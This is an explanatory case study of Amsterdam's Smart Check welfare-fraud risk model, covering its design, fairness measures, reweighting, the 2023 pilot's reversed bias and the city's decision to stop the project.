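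### Choosing whom to investigate

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends doubtful cases to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy.

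The city started designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial review. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. There was limited room for improvement. Caseworkers flagged about 70 in every 1,000 people, and perhaps 30 of those 70 had a real problem. A perfect model could have spared the other 40 a needless investigation and caught problems that caseworkers missed.

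Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a machine-learning model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model marked any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

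The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which was a weakness from the start. Investigators had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Like the tax authority's risk model, Amsterdam's model could also pick up any bias in the earlier checks.

### Everyone approved except the benefit recipients

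According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, the city completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment before the pilot. For each flagged application, the city planned to have one employee check whether the flag made sense, a second investigate and a third decide. Staff received training and instructions on not trusting the model too much.

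The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council did not. This committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and two more meetings failed to win it over. In March 2022 the council called for the city to stop. Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, an account on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, gives three objections:

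- Using characteristics such as age to predict wrongdoing was discriminatory.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put fraud at about 3 per cent of applications.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The designers responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but that could not answer the second objection, that the city shouldn't process so much data for so little benefit. Better design also could not give the elected city council democratic control over the project. Council members learned of it only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

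Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the Participation Council would ever have supported the project, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. Their objections could still be valid even if he is right. The council could advise the city but not refuse permission, so the people most exposed to the model's mistakes had less power over it than the officials who wanted it.

### Four measures of the same bias

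In May 2022 the city's analysts examined how the model handled about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

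The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a model counts as fair depends on how the tester measures its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
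|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing wrong whom the model flags (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

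The city chose to equalise the false positive share, since it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That is a defensible aim, but a model can meet it and still treat blameless people unequally. The figures above imply that 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants in the data had nothing wrong, compared with about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had brought the false positive share down to 13.7 per cent for both groups:

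false positive rate, Dutch = 13.7 ÷ 53 = 26%

false positive rate, non-Dutch = 13.7 ÷ 40 = 34%

A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about 30 per cent more likely to face an investigation. The gap would be smaller among ordinary applicants, because most people in both groups have done nothing wrong.

No choice of measure avoids this difficulty, because an imperfect model generally can't equalise all four measures when one group actually has more errors than another. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, concludes that such measures and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. The harm also depends on what happens to people after selection and whether they can effectively challenge a mistake.

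### Reweighting the past

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used a method called reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others during training.

Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom had a problem, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. A simple form of reweighting counts each Western problem case as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83. For cases with no problem, it swaps the two weights. Each group then has 50 weighted problem cases out of 100, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a migration background as signs of a problem.

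This corrects caseworkers' mistake if they had been unfairly suspicious of migrants, but it discards useful information if the difference was real. The city could not tell from its data which was true, because its investigators had supplied the labels.

After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the existing data, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and assessed applications better than an employee could.

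But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and this gap grew too. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because it had not included them in its bias analysis. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which tested the method in simulations, warns that its harms may not show up in overall accuracy or in comparisons of how often a model selects each group. It recommends checking each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

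Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that a model might treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every combination of traits soon leaves too few people in each group to measure fairness.

### The live pilot

Amsterdam used its pilot as another test the model had to pass, whereas American federal agencies can use a pilot to avoid some safeguards. Between spring and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

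The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The city gives a more favorable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, saying that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's accuracy is better supported because it rests on totals that the city itself produced, while the city's summary gives no figures.

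The two accounts of the bias are easier to reconcile. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated men and women identically would produce a gap at least that large by chance, in either direction, about one time in six. So the reporters may have measured the gap correctly, and the city may also have been right that it couldn't tell whether the model discriminated.

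The pilot's design made its results harder to interpret. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' first look, so nobody could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applicants. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up the comparison that had made its earlier test informative.

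### How a fair model becomes unfair

A model can pass a fairness test on past cases and fail it on new applicants. Suppose a hypothetical model flags everyone who has had several addresses. In the past cases, caseworkers chose 200 men and 200 women to investigate, and half of each group had a real problem. The new applicants are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and only 100 in each group have a real problem.

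| | Men, past | Women, past | Men, new | Women, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a real problem | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 20 | 180 | 270 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 10% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 25% | 25% | 75% | 82% |

On the past cases, the model is perfectly fair to men and women, and three-quarters of its flags are right. Among new applicants, most of its flags are wrong because many more people have no problem. It still flags 20 per cent of the men with no problem, but now flags 30 per cent of the women with no problem. Perhaps caseworkers used to recognise women who had moved several times after leaving a partner and didn't send them for investigation. The new applicants would then include women like these, while the past cases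 would not.

Something similar to the first effect probably happened in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applicants and that raising it would easily have fixed the excess of flags. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. Possible causes include chance, a change in who was applying, and a side effect of the reweighting. Caseworkers, too, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so these groups' applications may more often look suspicious for innocent reasons.

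### Who stopped it

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The project was required to prevent unintended discrimination, and he concluded that the city could not be certain it did. De Koning agreed that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city council endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

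The condition worked as a stopping rule, a requirement set in advance that determines when a trial must end. It put the burden of proof on the project, so an inconclusive result was enough to stop it. If critics had instead had to prove discrimination, Smart Check might well have continued.

However, no trial can prove that a model doesn't discriminate, so the rule, applied literally, would have stopped any model. In practice the alderman had to judge how much doubt was acceptable. A more useful rule would have set the largest acceptable gap between named groups and the number of applications needed to measure it. Under the same assumptions as before, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 22 per cent gap between men and women. Another year at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to between 5,400 and 8,000, so de Koning's request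 was statistically reasonable. But it would have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that might have been discriminating against them.

Politics also influenced the decision to stop. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The childcare benefits scandal had helped bring down the national government in 2021. In early November 2023, de Zwart had formally advised the city to stop. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes officials ending the project as political pressure mounted. In a city without that history, an alderman with the same results might have granted the extra year.

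### A cheap project with a good business case

Smart Check cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, according to an estimate the city gave the reporters. Existing staff had done most of the work, and nobody had told the city council the exact cost.

There appears to be no public record of a budget checkpoint at any stage. The project would probably have passed a purely financial one anyway. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year, enough to recover the €535,000 in under three months if running costs were small. It also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because applicants who are overpaid have to repay the excess. Before the pilot, a finance official would also have seen favourable test results and a full set of approvals.

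The model's low cost may have made it easier to stop. The city had no large contract to cancel, and nothing suggests it had already included the €2.4 million in its budget. Robodebt's ministers, by contrast, had announced their savings before the online system existed. A finance department could still have helped by paying for the pilot but withholding money for a full launch until the model had passed its tests on new applicants.

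### Careful process or easy approval?

Supporters of careful assessment can point out that Amsterdam looked for bias, found it twice and stopped before the model became routine. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that independent studies of such systems in real use are also scarce. Because Amsterdam's process was open, outsiders could check its results.

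De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He told the reporters that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". The official reviewers had all approved a model that failed within months, and the sceptical Participation Council had no power to stop it.

Evidence from the pilot ended Smart Check, which the documents alone had not stopped. The documents may have encouraged the city to run its bias tests and set its condition, but the published record doesn't show which of these steps the city would have taken without them. The Participation Council's advice changed the model's inputs, and the 2022 test led the team to retrain it. The paperwork was also slow to reflect the poor results. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate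 than caseworkers.

The faults appeared only when the model scored new applicants, but the city did not have to expose those applicants to real consequences. In 2022 it had let the model score applications and had investigators recheck the flags without affecting anyone's claim. It could have tested the reweighted model the same way on applications from 2023. Such a trial would take investigators' time and could not show how staff behave when they rely on the model, but it would reveal most errors before they hurt anyone.

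Some critics think no amount of testing would be enough. Amnesty International (2026) wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security, arguing that data about people are never objective and that there is "no technical way to fix societal issues". In May 2026 a Dutch state commission against discrimination urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

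Stopping the model did not remove the bias from welfare checks, because the work went back to caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the model did in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, therefore called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision." Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.
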